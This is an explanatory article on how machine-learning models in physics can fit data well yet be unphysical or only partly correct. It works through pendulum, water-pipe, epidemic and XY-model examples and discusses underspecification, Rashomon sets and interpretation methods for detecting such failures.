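# Unphysical and Partially Correct Solutions in Machine Learning, and How Model Interpretation Detects Them

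## What it means for an accurate model to be unphysical or only partly correct

In machine learning, a computer program works out a rule from examples instead of receiving it from a programmer. Physicists and Earth scientists use such rules to sort particle collisions, replace slow simulations with fast ones, and predict how a system will change over time. A rule found this way can match its data closely and still be wrong about the system that produced the data. Such a rule is an unphysical solution if it contradicts a physical law, and a partially correct solution if it matches the real system under some conditions but fails under others.

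Grojean, Paul and colleagues (2022) argued in *Interpretable machine learning in Physics*, a short comment addressed to physicists, that good predictions do not guarantee that the mathematics inside a model corresponds to the process in nature. They wrote that among the configurations a learning algorithm might settle into, "several solutions can easily be unphysical", and others may be right in only some of the states that the real system can explore. The comment later appeared in *Nature Reviews Physics* as *Lessons on interpretable machine learning from particle physics*, with a summary that makes the stronger claim that without interpretability, nothing guarantees that the outcome of a learning algorithm is correct or robust. Grojean and colleagues did not count such solutions or give an example of one. Their worked example, a search for Higgs bosons produced together with bottom quarks,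 shows how to interpret a model that works. Support for the claim has to come from elsewhere, and simple mechanical systems are a good place to look because physicists already know the correct solutions.

### Models, training and held-out tests

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026), a review for particle physicists and astronomers, defines a model as any fixed function that turns an input measurement into a prediction, given the values of its parameters. Parameters are adjustable numbers, and one complete set of their values is a parameter configuration. A straight line has two parameters, a slope and an intercept. Newton's law of gravity is also a model under this definition, and its single parameter is the gravitational constant. A neural network passes its inputs through layers of simple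 units, multiplying them by adjustable weights on the way, and may have from a few thousand to billions of parameters.

Training is the search for a configuration that makes the model's errors small. The program scores the errors with a loss, very often the mean squared error:

L = (1/N) Σ (prediction − measured value)²

where the sum runs over N examples. The loss on the examples used for training is the training loss, and a low value means little by itself. Gambhir and colleagues give the extreme case, a look-up table that stores every training example. Its training loss is zero, and it has nothing to offer for any input it does not contain. Milder versions of this fault go by the name of overfitting: the model reproduces accidents of its particular examples, such as measurement noise. The usual defence is to keep part of the data back, train on the rest and then compute the loss on the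 held-out part. An overfitted model does well on the first set and badly on the second.

That defence is limited because researchers commonly split one data set at random, so the held-out examples come from the training distribution and sample the same states with the same frequencies as the training examples. The accessible states, meaning all the conditions the real system can be in, may extend much further. In *Interpretability of machine-learning models in physical sciences*, Ghiringhelli (2021) called good predictions on test data from the training distribution almost routine and said the real scientific interest lies in data that differ significantly from it.

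### A pendulum with the wrong force law

Gravity pulls a displaced pendulum back towards the vertical with a force proportional to the sine of its angle θ. In units that set the strength of gravity and the length of the pendulum to 1, the law of motion is

d²θ/dt² = −sin θ.

The sine of a small angle is nearly equal to the angle in radians. *An introduction to Neural Networks for Physicists* (2025) uses this approximation in a teaching exercise where a network estimates the strength of gravity from a record of a pendulum's angles.

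Suppose a data set contains only swings below 10 degrees, and a learning algorithm returns a restoring force proportional to the angle, d²θ/dt² = −θ. The two laws compare as follows.

| Angle | True force (sin θ) | Learned force (θ) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.174 | 0.175 | 0.5% |
| 30° | 0.500 | 0.524 | 4.7% |
| 60° | 0.866 | 1.047 | 21% |
| 90° | 1.000 | 1.571 | 57% |
| 150° | 0.500 | 2.618 | 424% |

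Inside the training range, the error never exceeds about half a percent. A least-squares fit to angles spread evenly over the range lowers the slope from 1 to about 0.997, which reduces the worst error to about 0.3%. Ordinary measurement noise would hide an error of that size. Testing on held-out swings would not reveal it, since they also lie below 10 degrees, and neither would recording a thousand more small swings. But the learned law gives every swing the same period, whereas a real pendulum released from 90 degrees takes about 18% longer to complete a swing than one released from a very small angle.

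With very precise data, a flexible network could pick up the slight bend in the sine curve even below 10 degrees, but that would not determine what it predicts at 90 degrees, where it has no data. *Extrapolation and learning equations* (2016) describes a test with a wider range of data. The pendulum data cover more than half a period of the sine, which should be enough to identify the formula. A standard neural network and support vector regression, another flexible curve-fitting method, only interpolated between the training values and failed badly far outside them. A network designed to produce equations found the sine, and so gave correct values for any input.

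A law that holds in only some states can still be a good law. Ghiringhelli's example is Newtonian gravity, which is very accurate within a range that physicists understand well, while general relativity applies more widely but is more complex. The range of states over which a law or a learned model holds to a stated accuracy is its domain of validity. Physicists who use the small-angle formula know roughly where it stops working, but a trained network comes with no information about where it will fail, and its held-out score does not provide any.

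### A pendulum that gains energy

Now take a learned law that has the sine right and a small error elsewhere:

d²θ/dt² = −sin θ + εω, with ε = 0.001,

where ω is the speed at which the angle changes. The extra term pushes the pendulum in whatever direction it is already moving. The energy is E = ½ω² + (1 − cos θ), and substituting the learned law gives its rate of change:

dE/dt = εω².

This is never negative, so the pendulum gains energy whenever it moves. For small swings the gain is about 0.6% per period, and the energy doubles after roughly 110 periods. A real undriven, frictionless pendulum would not gain energy at any amplitude.

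On small swings, though, the error in the acceleration is at most 0.1% of the peak value. This is smaller than the small-angle law's error at 10 degrees, so a held-out test that scored accelerations could rate the energy-creating model at least as highly as the small-angle one. Adding large swings to the data would reveal the small-angle law's error. It would do little to reveal the energy-creating model's error, which stays small in the accelerations and builds up only when the model runs for a long time.

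The small-angle law conserves energy, but it describes a different system, a weight on an ideal spring, which resembles a pendulum near the vertical. A partially correct model like this can also be unphysical. After a full turn, a pendulum hangs straight down again and the force on it is zero, but the small-angle law gives a larger force there than at any point during the turn. In those states, the law is unphysical because it breaks a symmetry of the system.

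Trained networks show this kind of energy error in practice. In *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics*, Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe (2026) trained a plain network with 8,642 parameters on simulated frictionless pendulum swings. The network takes the pendulum's angle and momentum and predicts how fast each is changing. Its mean squared error on held-out data was about 2 × 10⁻⁷, and over the first third of a period its predicted paths were nearly indistinguishable from the true ones. When the researchers ran the model for longer, its average energy error grew 33-fold by about 16 periods, from under 0.0003 to about 0.009, for swings whose energy was typically around 0.2. The numerical solver kept the energy constant to about one part in ten billion when applied to the exact law, so it did not cause the drift. The drift appeared in low-, medium-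 and high-energy swings, although its size varied widely between training runs. Kemunto and colleagues report only the size of the error, not whether the pendulum gained energy, which would require a motor, or lost it, which would require friction.

In *Hamiltonian Neural Networks*, Greydanus, Dzamba and Yosinski (2019) found that a plain network's simulation of a frictionless weight on a spring drifted to higher or lower energies. They compared it with a network designed to conserve a quantity close to energy. The held-out losses were practically the same, 0.037 for the plain network and 0.036 for the other, but the energy errors were 0.17 and 0.00038. For a pendulum, the losses were again practically the same, but the gap in energy error was much narrower, 0.042 against 0.025, and a rerun in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Representation for Symplectic Learning* (2025) gave similar results. The problem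 sometimes shows up in ordinary tests too. When Greydanus and colleagues simulated two bodies orbiting each other, the plain network's held-out loss was also worse, by a factor of about ten.

### Reading a model and checking it against physics

Because a model's score may not reveal the fault, someone has to examine what the model has learned. Gambhir and colleagues divide this work into interpretability and explainability. Interpretability concerns a model's structure, meaning whether a person can understand, or at least approximate, how it gets from input to output. Explainability concerns its scientific content, meaning whether a person can connect that structure to existing knowledge of the system. For example, Newton's law is equally interpretable whatever the value of its constant, because its form stays the same, but deciding which value is right requires knowledge from outside the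 formula.

Detecting an unphysical solution takes both access to the model's structure or behaviour and knowledge of physics. In the energy-creating pendulum, a reader of the equation can see a term proportional to speed but cannot tell from its form alone that it is a mistake. With a minus sign, the term would be ordinary friction, which real pendulums have. The reader needs physics to recognise that the plus sign means the term adds energy, and that a frictionless pendulum should have no such term of either sign. But a physicist who cannot examine the model's structure or behaviour has nothing to apply that knowledge to. Gambhir and colleagues therefore treat explanation as a second step that always needs some interpretation first.

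Rowan and Doostan (2025), in *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, make a similar point with a thought experiment. An elastic beam is fixed at one end, and a force F on the free end moves it by a distance u. A fitting program returns

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²,

with both coefficients positive. The formula could hardly be easier to read. It also implies that beyond F = λ₁/(2λ₂) a harder push moves the beam less, and beyond twice that force the beam bends towards the push. An engineer will reject this on sight. But let F stand for hours of study and u for a test result relative to the average, and it is no longer clear where the formula stops making sense. Rowan and Doostan conclude that a short equation is not enough, and that interpretation in science means connecting an expression to underlying principles. They call this interpretability, where Gambhir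 and colleagues would say explainability; the literature has not settled its vocabulary.

None of this requires following every number in a large network. Gambhir and colleagues allow for partial interpretation, in which a model whose workings stay opaque can still be explainable if researchers have tested it in different limits and regimes and understand in physical terms where it fails. One such test is to let the pendulum run for 16 periods and check its energy.

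Methods of interpretation also differ in scope. A local interpretation explains a single prediction, while a global one describes what the model does across its inputs. The choice matters a lot when a solution is only partially correct. For example, under the small-angle law, the slope of the predicted force with respect to the angle is always 1. At 8 degrees the true slope is 0.99, so a local interpretation there would show no problem, but at 90 degrees the true slope is zero.

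Interpretation can also be intrinsic or post-hoc. Intrinsic interpretation comes from the model's design, as when a researcher fits a short formula from the start. Post-hoc interpretation analyzes a model after training, as is usual with neural networks. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025) observe in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* that it is usually easy to check whether a network has learned a concept researchers already have in mind, but usually very difficult to find a new concept without any initial idea. Researchers who already know the relevant physical law therefore have the easier task.

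The methods fall into five families. Attribution, usually with Shapley values, divides a prediction into contributions from the input variables, which can expose dependence on a variable that should not matter. Response tests change an input in a way that has a known physical effect, such as releasing the pendulum from 90 degrees, and compare the model's output with that effect. In formula extraction, a program searches for a short equation that reproduces the model's behavior, so that a physicist can see whether it contains θ or sin θ. Researchers can also inspect a network's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, and alter some of them to find out which ones carry an effect. Finally, they can train several models that fit the data equally well and look for states in which the predictions disagree.

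## Why many parameter configurations fit the same data

Below 10 degrees, the small-angle pendulum law fits the data almost as well as the true law. In machine learning, too, different parameter configurations commonly fit the same data about equally well, for one of three reasons. Two configurations can compute the same function, compute functions that agree on the data but differ elsewhere, or compute functions that differ even on the data, but by less than the measurement noise.

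### Different numbers, same function

Each hidden unit in a neural network, meaning a unit between the inputs and the output, applies a simple function to the sum of its weighted inputs. Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of parameters. The output stays the same for every possible input because the next layer still adds up the same numbers. A layer of 200 units has 200! possible orderings, a number with 375 digits. Glukhov (2026), in *Position*, a paper on whether a trained model has a definite identity, points out that deeper networks allow such swaps separately in each layer. In some networks, parameters can also change continuously without affecting the output. For example, if a component uses vectors only through their dot products, rotating all the vectors together leaves its output the same.

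Another harmless change involves the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. For any positive number c,

ReLU(cz) = c · ReLU(z).

Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and constant term while halving its outgoing weights therefore leaves the network's function unchanged.

Configurations that compute the same function make the same predictions in every accessible state, so either all of them respect a given physical law or none does. They cause problems only for someone interpreting the weights. Unit 17 in one network may compute the same thing as unit 140 in another, and the size of a single weight means little by itself.

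Networks can also compute the same outputs in different ways internally. Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Model Multiplicity in Deep Learning*, distinguish differences in what networks compute internally from differences in what they predict. Networks that make different predictions must differ internally, but networks can differ internally and still give the same prediction for a particular input. Heljakka and colleagues argue that any internal difference, apart from trivial ones such as reordering units, implies a different prediction for some other input. This does not hold in general, because a network can contain extra units whose contributions cancel for every input.

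### Functions that agree on the data and differ elsewhere

Two water pipes join and feed a third. Let x₁ and x₂ be the flows in, and y the flow out, all in litres per second. While an engineer was collecting the data, the second pipe always carried twice as much water as the first, so every record has x₂ = 2x₁ and y = 3x₁. A linear model with weights w₁ and w₂ predicts

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ = (w₁ + 2w₂)x₁,

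and its error is zero on every record whenever w₁ + 2w₂ = 3. This is one equation with two unknowns, so it has infinitely many solutions. Now someone shuts the second pipe, which puts the system in the state (1, 0). No record contains that state.

| Configuration (w₁, w₂) | Prediction at (1, 2), in the data | Prediction at (1, 0), not in the data |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 |
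| (−1, 2) | 3 | −1 |

Water does not appear or vanish at the junction, so (1, 1) is the correct law. With the second pipe shut, (3, 0) predicts three litres out for every litre in, and (−1, 2) predicts that water also enters through the outlet, which leaves it no way out. Both solutions are unphysical, yet both exactly fit every record the engineer has.

As with the pendulum's small swings, held-out or additional records of the same kind would not help, because they only repeat the equation w₁ + 2w₂ = 3. But one record with the second pipe shut would add the equation w₁ = 1, leaving only the correct law.

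### How the algorithm chooses

A training program returns an answer anyway. Many fitting programs return the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, known as the minimum-norm solution. Substituting w₁ = 3 − 2w₂ gives

w₁² + w₂² = 9 − 12w₂ + 5w₂²,

which is smallest at w₂ = 1.2, so w₁ = 0.6. The sum of squares is 1.8, compared with 2 for the correct law. At (1, 0), the minimum-norm solution predicts an outflow of 0.6, and 40% of the water has disappeared. The data gave no reason to choose this solution over the correct one. The choice came entirely from the program's preference for small weights.

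Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, can arrive at the same answer without an explicit preference for small weights. It changes the weights step by step in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. For the linear pipe model, each record moves the weights along the direction (x₁, x₂), which is always a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore only move along the line w₂ = 2w₁, and they stop where it crosses w₁ + 2w₂ = 3, at (0.6, 1.2). Weights that start at (1, 0) end at (1.4, 0.8), and weights that start at (0.5, 0) happen to end at the correct law, (1, 1). In practice, a network's starting weights are usually random.

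Other routine choices also change the answer. Some programs minimise |w₁| + |w₂| instead, because this tends to produce formulas with few terms. Here it gives (0, 1.5), which predicts no outflow at (1, 0). Researchers also often divide each input by its typical size before training. Doing that here and then taking the minimum-norm solution gives a predicted outflow of 1.5 at the same point. A tendency to select some functions over others that fit the data equally well is called an inductive bias. Every learning algorithm has one, but it may not favour functions that conserve water.

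### Null spaces and flat directions

Going from (3, 0) to (1, 1), and from there to (−1, 2), means adding (−2, 1) each time. This changes nothing on the data because −2x₁ + x₂ = 0 in every record. The same thing happens in any linear model. Put the inputs in a matrix X with one row per record and one column per input, so that the predictions are Xw. The null space of X is the set of vectors v for which

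Xv = 0.

Adding any vector v with Xv = 0 to the weights does not change any prediction on the data. If X has p columns and rank r (the number of linearly independent columns), these vectors form a null space of p − r dimensions. For the pipes, p = 2 and r = 1, so the null space has one dimension. A linear model with 100 weights and 60 records has at least 40 independent directions in which the weights can change without affecting those predictions. The data determine the prediction for a new state only if that state is a weighted sum of states in the data. They do not determine the prediction for (1, 0), because it is not a multiple of (1, 2).

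In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) analyzed a simplified network in which the first layer has fixed random weights and only the second layer learns. When the network had more hidden units than training examples, they used the minimum-norm solution. In the limit of very large networks and data sets, two networks with different random first layers had indistinguishable errors on the training distribution. But a small shift in the inputs, designed to increase one network's error, roughly tripled that error and had very little effect on the other network's.

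Nonlinear models have flat directions instead of a single null space. Near a configuration w* where the loss L is lowest, a small change δ gives

L(w* + δ) ≈ L(w*) + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A direction is flat if Hδ is zero, or so close to zero that the loss hardly rises. In a linear model with a mean squared error, H = (2/N)XᵀX, so the exactly flat directions are the null space of X. In a nonlinear model the flat directions can change from one configuration to the next, so the equally good configurations may lie along a curve.

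An epidemic model used by D'Amour and colleagues has such a curve. It divides a population of N people into susceptible, infected and recovered, and the number infected, I, changes as

dI/dt = βIS/N − I/D,

where S is the number still susceptible, β is the rate of transmission and D is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts fix only that difference. If infections grow at 0.2 per day, doubling every three and a half days, all of the following values fit.

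| D (days) | β (per day) | β − 1/D | Largest share of the population infected at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 48% |

D'Amour and colleagues generated their data from this same model, so its equations were exactly right. They then fitted β and D to the early infections by gradient descent. The starting value of D determined which pair the program returned. Some pairs fitted the early data equally well but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Epidemiologists resolve this ambiguity with other evidence, such as how long patients carry the virus and how often people meet.

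### What better measurements can settle

Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if the data determine its value. A parameter is structurally unidentifiable if even unlimited, noise-free data from a given experiment would not determine it. For example, a weight on a spring obeys d²x/dt² = −(k/m)x, where k is the spring's stiffness and m is the mass. A record of the weight's positions, however precise, can give only the ratio k/m, so a researcher who wants the mass has to put the weight on a scale.

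A parameter can also be structurally identifiable but not practically identifiable, which means that perfect data would determine it but the available data do not. Early in an epidemic, for example, each infection slightly reduces the number of susceptible people, so growth is never exactly exponential, and perfect case counts would determine β and D separately. But the noise in real counts is far larger than this deviation from exponential growth. More precise measurements or data from later in the epidemic help.

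Sameni (2023), in *Beyond Convergence*, tested identifiability with a simulation of a person walking on springy legs. Sameni used a deep neural network to estimate the walker's mass, leg stiffness and natural leg length from motion data, but it could recover only some of them. Sameni attributed this to the experimental setup and concluded that training the network for longer would not help and that researchers would have to collect different data.

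The pipes can show the practical version too. Suppose the second flow is not exactly twice the first but typically strays from that by 0.01 litres per second. The correct law (1, 1) and the wrong law (−1, 2) now make slightly different predictions on the data, typically 0.01 apart. In general, if the predictions of a correct and a wrong model typically differ by d, and each measurement of the output has independent noise of typical size σ, the wrong model's mean squared error is higher by d² on average. With N held-out records, chance alone moves the gap between the two scores by about 2σd/√N. The gap is twice as large as that chance variation when

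N = 16σ²/d².

With a flow meter whose noise is 0.1, it would take about 1,600 records to tell the two laws apart. With a few hundred, the wrong law could easily score better, even though the laws' predictions differ by 2 litres per second once the second pipe is shut. More records of the same kind would eventually distinguish the laws, which was impossible when the ratio was exact.

Genetic data often contain such nearly redundant inputs, because people tend to inherit neighbouring variants together. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 linear models that predict the pressure inside the eye. They grouped closely correlated variants into clusters, and each model used a different combination of variants, one from each cluster. The models performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their scores varied far more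 for participants outside that group. A model's rank on the first test correlated only weakly (0.135) with its rank on the second.

### The Rashomon set

The set of all models that come close to the best one is the Rashomon set. Let F be a class of models, L(f) the loss of a model f, and f* the model in F with the lowest loss. For a tolerance ε, the Rashomon set is

R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }.

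In the original pipe data, with flows scaled so that the average of x₁² is 1, the mean squared error is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 3)². With a tolerance of 0.01, every configuration with w₁ + 2w₂ between 2.9 and 3.1 therefore fits the data. These configurations form a narrow, infinitely long strip. More precise measurements justify a smaller tolerance, which narrows the strip, but it remains infinitely long until the engineer records flows in a different ratio.

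The Rashomon set depends on the class of models, the data and the loss, as *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) notes. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) contrasts definitions based on the fit to the training data with the more traditional ones based on unseen data. A look-up table of the training data would meet the first kind of definition, even though it fails on unseen data. Finding every member of the set is computationally infeasible in general, according to *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026), so researchers usually work with a sample.

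The name comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who described what he called the Rashomon effect in 2001. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) traces the term to Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film, which presents four different views of the same murder. Breiman was already concerned with interpretation, and *Rashomon in the Streets* recounts his point that equally good models can assign different importance to the same input variables.

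Environmental scientists call a closely related problem equifinality. In *Validation and Equifinality* (2019), the hydrologist Keith Beven uses the term for cases where many model structures, parameter sets and auxiliary conditions fit the available observations acceptably. For example, two sets of parameter values in a river model might both reproduce the flow at the gauge, even though one sends more of the rain through the soil and the other sends more over the surface. Beven warns that models that fit equally well may give different predictions when conditions change. New observations can rule out some of the models, but it is hard to decide how strongly an observation should count against a model when the errors in the data are poorly understood.

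Researchers disagree somewhat about where large Rashomon sets come from. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) attributes the effect to noise and suggests that it may be weaker in problems without noise. *VAR* (2025), summarising earlier theory, adds that a finite data set makes several indistinguishable models inevitable. Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because the pipe records contain none and an infinite line of models still fits them perfectly. In physics, training data often come from simulations with very little noise, so states missing from the data are probably the bigger worry.

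### Retraining with a different random seed

To see whether large networks have the same freedom, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network several times, changing as little as possible between runs. Often they changed only the random seed, which determines things like the starting weights and the order of the examples. They first checked that the models scored nearly the same on a standard held-out test. Then they applied stress tests, which use specially chosen inputs to check for behavior that the standard test does not measure. If the data favored a model with a particular fault, every copy should show that fault to a similar degree. Large differences between the copies would mean that the data did not determine the behavior, which D'Amour and colleagues called underspecification.

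One experiment stress-tested 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier at the time, on the usual test photographs with strong artificial distortions added.

| Test | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
|---|---|---|
| Standard photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |

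A copy's score on the standard test poorly predicted its score on the distorted images. A larger classifier, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, showed the same pattern. Across 30 copies of this classifier, the standard deviation of the scores was 0.1 points on the standard test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

Changing the measuring instrument had a similar effect. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a network to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, then tested them on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data. For two of the copies, they compared the predicted risk of disease with how often it was present. These two behaved almost identically on the four camera types in the training data but clearly differently on the fifth. The evidence was weaker in a similar experiment on skin conditions, where chance variation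 in small groups of patients could explain most of the differences between copies.

Two models with the same accuracy can make mistakes on different examples, so comparing only their total accuracy can miss differences between them. Heljakka and colleagues objected that D'Amour and colleagues made only this comparison, but D'Amour and colleagues' published paper also reports some disagreements between individual predictions. Pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the standard test photographs, despite nearly equal accuracy, and on 51% of a set that showed objects in unusual settings.

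Researchers have since found the same thing in newer systems. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) trained a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of clean recordings. The share of words the copies got wrong varied by 0.04 percentage points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The copy with the best score on the first test had the worst score on the second. All six copies started from identical weights, so the differences must have arisen during training. Switching off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network, removed only a small part of the variation. Ginjala and colleagues think the order of the examples is probably the main cause. Order could not matter in the linear pipe model, because every record pushes the weights along the same line, but in a network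 the direction of each push depends on the current weights.

In the same experiments, the seed's influence depended on the training data. Ginjala and colleagues compared it with that of a deliberate design change, using 30 measures of how unevenly errors fell on different groups of speakers. With 460 hours of recordings, the seed caused more variation than the design change on 23 of the measures. With 960 hours that included more difficult speech, it did so on only 6. But going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings increased the variation between seeds.

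Seed effects also complicate claims that one design is better than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, adds the variation between seeds to the statistical test and finds that researchers then need stronger evidence to support such claims.

Some climate models run a small, slow simulation of clouds inside each cell of a coarse global grid, and researchers would like to replace it with a fast neural network. Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Crowdsourcing the Frontier*, trained 90 such networks, using three seeds for each combination of six architectures and five training setups. Held-out scores hardly varied between seeds. The networks then ran inside the climate model, where each prediction affects the next input and errors can accumulate over simulated years. Most runs were stable, but in several combinations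 one seed's run crashed while the other two finished. With one architecture and a longer list of input variables, only one of the three runs finished.

Comparing seeds would not have exposed every error in those runs. All six architectures, in every setup, predicted too little atmospheric water vapour, particularly in the tropics. Agreement between models is therefore weak evidence that they are right, since they may share a fault that comes from the data or something else they have in common.

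Held-out scores can still be informative, however. In *Navigating the Noise*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained 2,970 networks for a simpler climate model, varying their design, size and training settings. For the baseline design, the ranking by held-out heating error closely matched the ranking by temperature error inside the climate model, with a correlation of 0.855 among the runs that did not crash. For a version without dropout, the correlation was only 0.353. Training on three climates instead of one, with about the same total amount of data, made no detectable difference to the held-out error in the original climate. But the share of networks that completed a simulated year without crashing rose from 43% to 70%, and the temperature errors of those that completed it were smaller.

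## How a model comes to be right in only some states

### What an average score leaves out

A held-out score is an average in which each state counts in proportion to how often it occurs. If a state s makes up a share pₛ of the data and the model's mean squared error there is eₛ, then

MSE = Σ pₛeₛ.

Researchers often convert this into R², the share of the data's variance that a model accounts for:

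R² = 1 − MSE / variance.

Suppose a model is perfect except in a state that makes up one example in a thousand. In that state, its mean squared error equals the variance of the data, which is the error from always guessing the overall average. The model is therefore close to useless there, yet its R² is 0.999.

| Share of the data | Typical error in that state, in standard deviations | Loss of R² |
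|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.001 |
| None | Any | 0 |

Squaring the errors gives large ones more weight, so a very bad failure in a fairly rare state would show up in the score. But a milder failure stays hidden in both the training loss and the held-out score. A test set of 1,000 examples also has a 37% chance of containing none from a state that makes up 0.1% of the data.

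Training minimises the same average. If a rare state makes up one in a thousand training examples, reducing its squared error by one unit lowers the loss only if the squared error on the other examples rises by less than about a thousandth of a unit on average. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau et al., 2026), a review of 73 papers, describes a likely example from the western United States. Machine-learning forecasts for more than two weeks ahead were more accurate on average than physics-based ones, but most of the worst machine-learning forecasts came during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well.

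### Basins of attraction

A ball rolling with friction over ground with two dips comes to rest in one of them, depending on where it starts and how fast. Each resting place is an attractor, a long-term behavior that the system settles into, and the starting conditions that lead to it form its basin of attraction. If every recording shows the ball settling in the right-hand dip, the recordings contain no data from the other basin, however long they are.

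*Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Göring, Hess and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a model can learn a system's law of motion from some of its basins and get the others right. One of its test systems, the Duffing oscillator, behaves like the ball. In a simple version, the force at position x is x − x³, plus friction, and the ball can settle at x = 1 or x = −1. Near x = 1, x − x³ is close to the straight line −2(x − 1), so a model that learned this line would fit small movements there very well. But the model would have only one resting place, and it would predict a force of 4 at x = −1, where the true force is zero.

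Training data that covered the first basin completely would not solve the problem. Göring and colleagues proved that infinitely many smooth laws of motion reproduce the training basins exactly but have at least some fixed amount of error in the others. Paths never cross from one basin into another, so changing the law inside the second basin leaves every path in the first unchanged. The result holds for any training loss, but the proof excludes systems in which a single path comes arbitrarily close to every unseen state.

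Göring and colleagues trained three widely used kinds of model on four paths from one basin of the Duffing oscillator, 50 times each. They measured how closely the time each model spends in each region matches the real system, and the share of starting points from which the model's long-term behavior is wrong. They avoided squared error because it can fail to reveal that a model lacks an attractor, and because even a perfect model of a chaotic system soon drifts away from the recorded path. All three kinds of model matched the system in the training basin but failed in the other one, and more data from the training basin did not help.

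The networks were flexible enough to represent both basins, since the same designs learned both when the data included both. Göring and colleagues then continued training 20 networks that had learned both basins, using data from only one. The error in that basin stayed about the same, while the error in the other rose about 20-fold. Without data from the second basin, the loss had more flat or slightly descending directions, and training moved the weights along them. The starting weights also contribute, because a new network with the small random weights that researchers normally use has a single resting state, and fitting data from one basin does not require another.

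SINDy, a method that builds an equation from a list of candidate terms, can do better. Göring and colleagues proved that if the list contains the right terms, one path from one basin is usually enough to recover the law everywhere. The exception resembles the water pipes. For example, if the path is the circle x² + y² = 1, then x² + y² − 1 is zero at every recorded point, so adding any multiple of it to the law doesn't change how well the law fits the data. When the list lacked the cubic term, SINDy's law for the Duffing oscillator was correct near the data at best. Using a much longer list doesn't help, because many laws can then fit the data, and for systems like the brain or the climate nobody knows the correct list.

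A system can also enter an unseen regime when outside conditions push it past a tipping point. *Topological Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Trede, Doll and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, analyzes networks that learn a whole family of related systems, with a few adjustable numbers to represent the conditions in each. In a real system, a change in one condition usually affects only a few terms. In the epidemic model, for example, the transmission rate appears only where susceptible people become infected. The networks let each condition affect almost everything. The training data determine the effects that matter but leave the others unconstrained, and the resulting error grows in proportion to how far conditions move from the training range. This error can produce tipping points that the real system does not have.

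Trede and colleagues penalised these superfluous effects and gave the network separate numbers for where the resting states lie and for how the system moves around them. They report accurate predictions beyond tipping points without any training data from the other side. Their analysis assumes that the condition enters the equations proportionally, possibly after a change of variable. Many textbook models meet this assumption. It is much weaker than knowing the full list of terms, but it still has to come from outside the data.

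### A substitute for the right quantity

Even when the data include every regime, a model can use the wrong quantity to tell the regimes apart. The XY model is a square grid of arrows, called spins, that can point in any direction in the plane and have less energy when neighbours line up. Heat creates vortices, points around which the spins turn through a full circle, and antivortices, around which they turn the other way. At low temperatures, each vortex stays close to an antivortex. Above a temperature of about 0.893, in the XY model's units, the pairs separate, a change called the Kosterlitz–Thouless transition.

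Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, trained networks to classify a grid as above or below the transition using only its spins. They simulated grids 8 to 64 spins wide and used 1,000 training examples at each of 64 temperatures. A convolutional network, the type commonly used for images, classified the grids well, and its accuracy improved with grid size. But the evidence suggests that it used the magnetization, which is the length of the average spin, and not the vortices.

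In an infinite grid, the magnetization is zero at every temperature above absolute zero, so it cannot mark the transition. In a finite grid, it is positive and falls as the temperature rises. At the transition, it shrinks with the width L of the grid as

magnetization ∝ L^(−1/8),

so halving it takes a grid 256 times as wide. On a grid of ordinary size, a network can therefore separate the two regimes with a simple threshold, although the right threshold depends on the size. Beach and colleagues trained a new network for each size, which allowed each one to find its own.

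They inferred this from two observations. In theory, the apparent transition temperature of a small grid differs from that of an infinite one, and the gap narrows as the grid grows. Networks that received the vortices as input followed this trend, but the convolutional network trained on raw spins showed no clear trend. Beach and colleagues also trained new networks on data relabelled around false transition temperatures. On the largest grids, these networks learned any false boundary below the real one with more than 98.5% accuracy. Vortices would be little help below the real transition, because cold grids all contain few of them, whereas the magnetization changes with temperature. This evidence is indirect, since nobody altered the magnetization to see whether the networks' answers changed.

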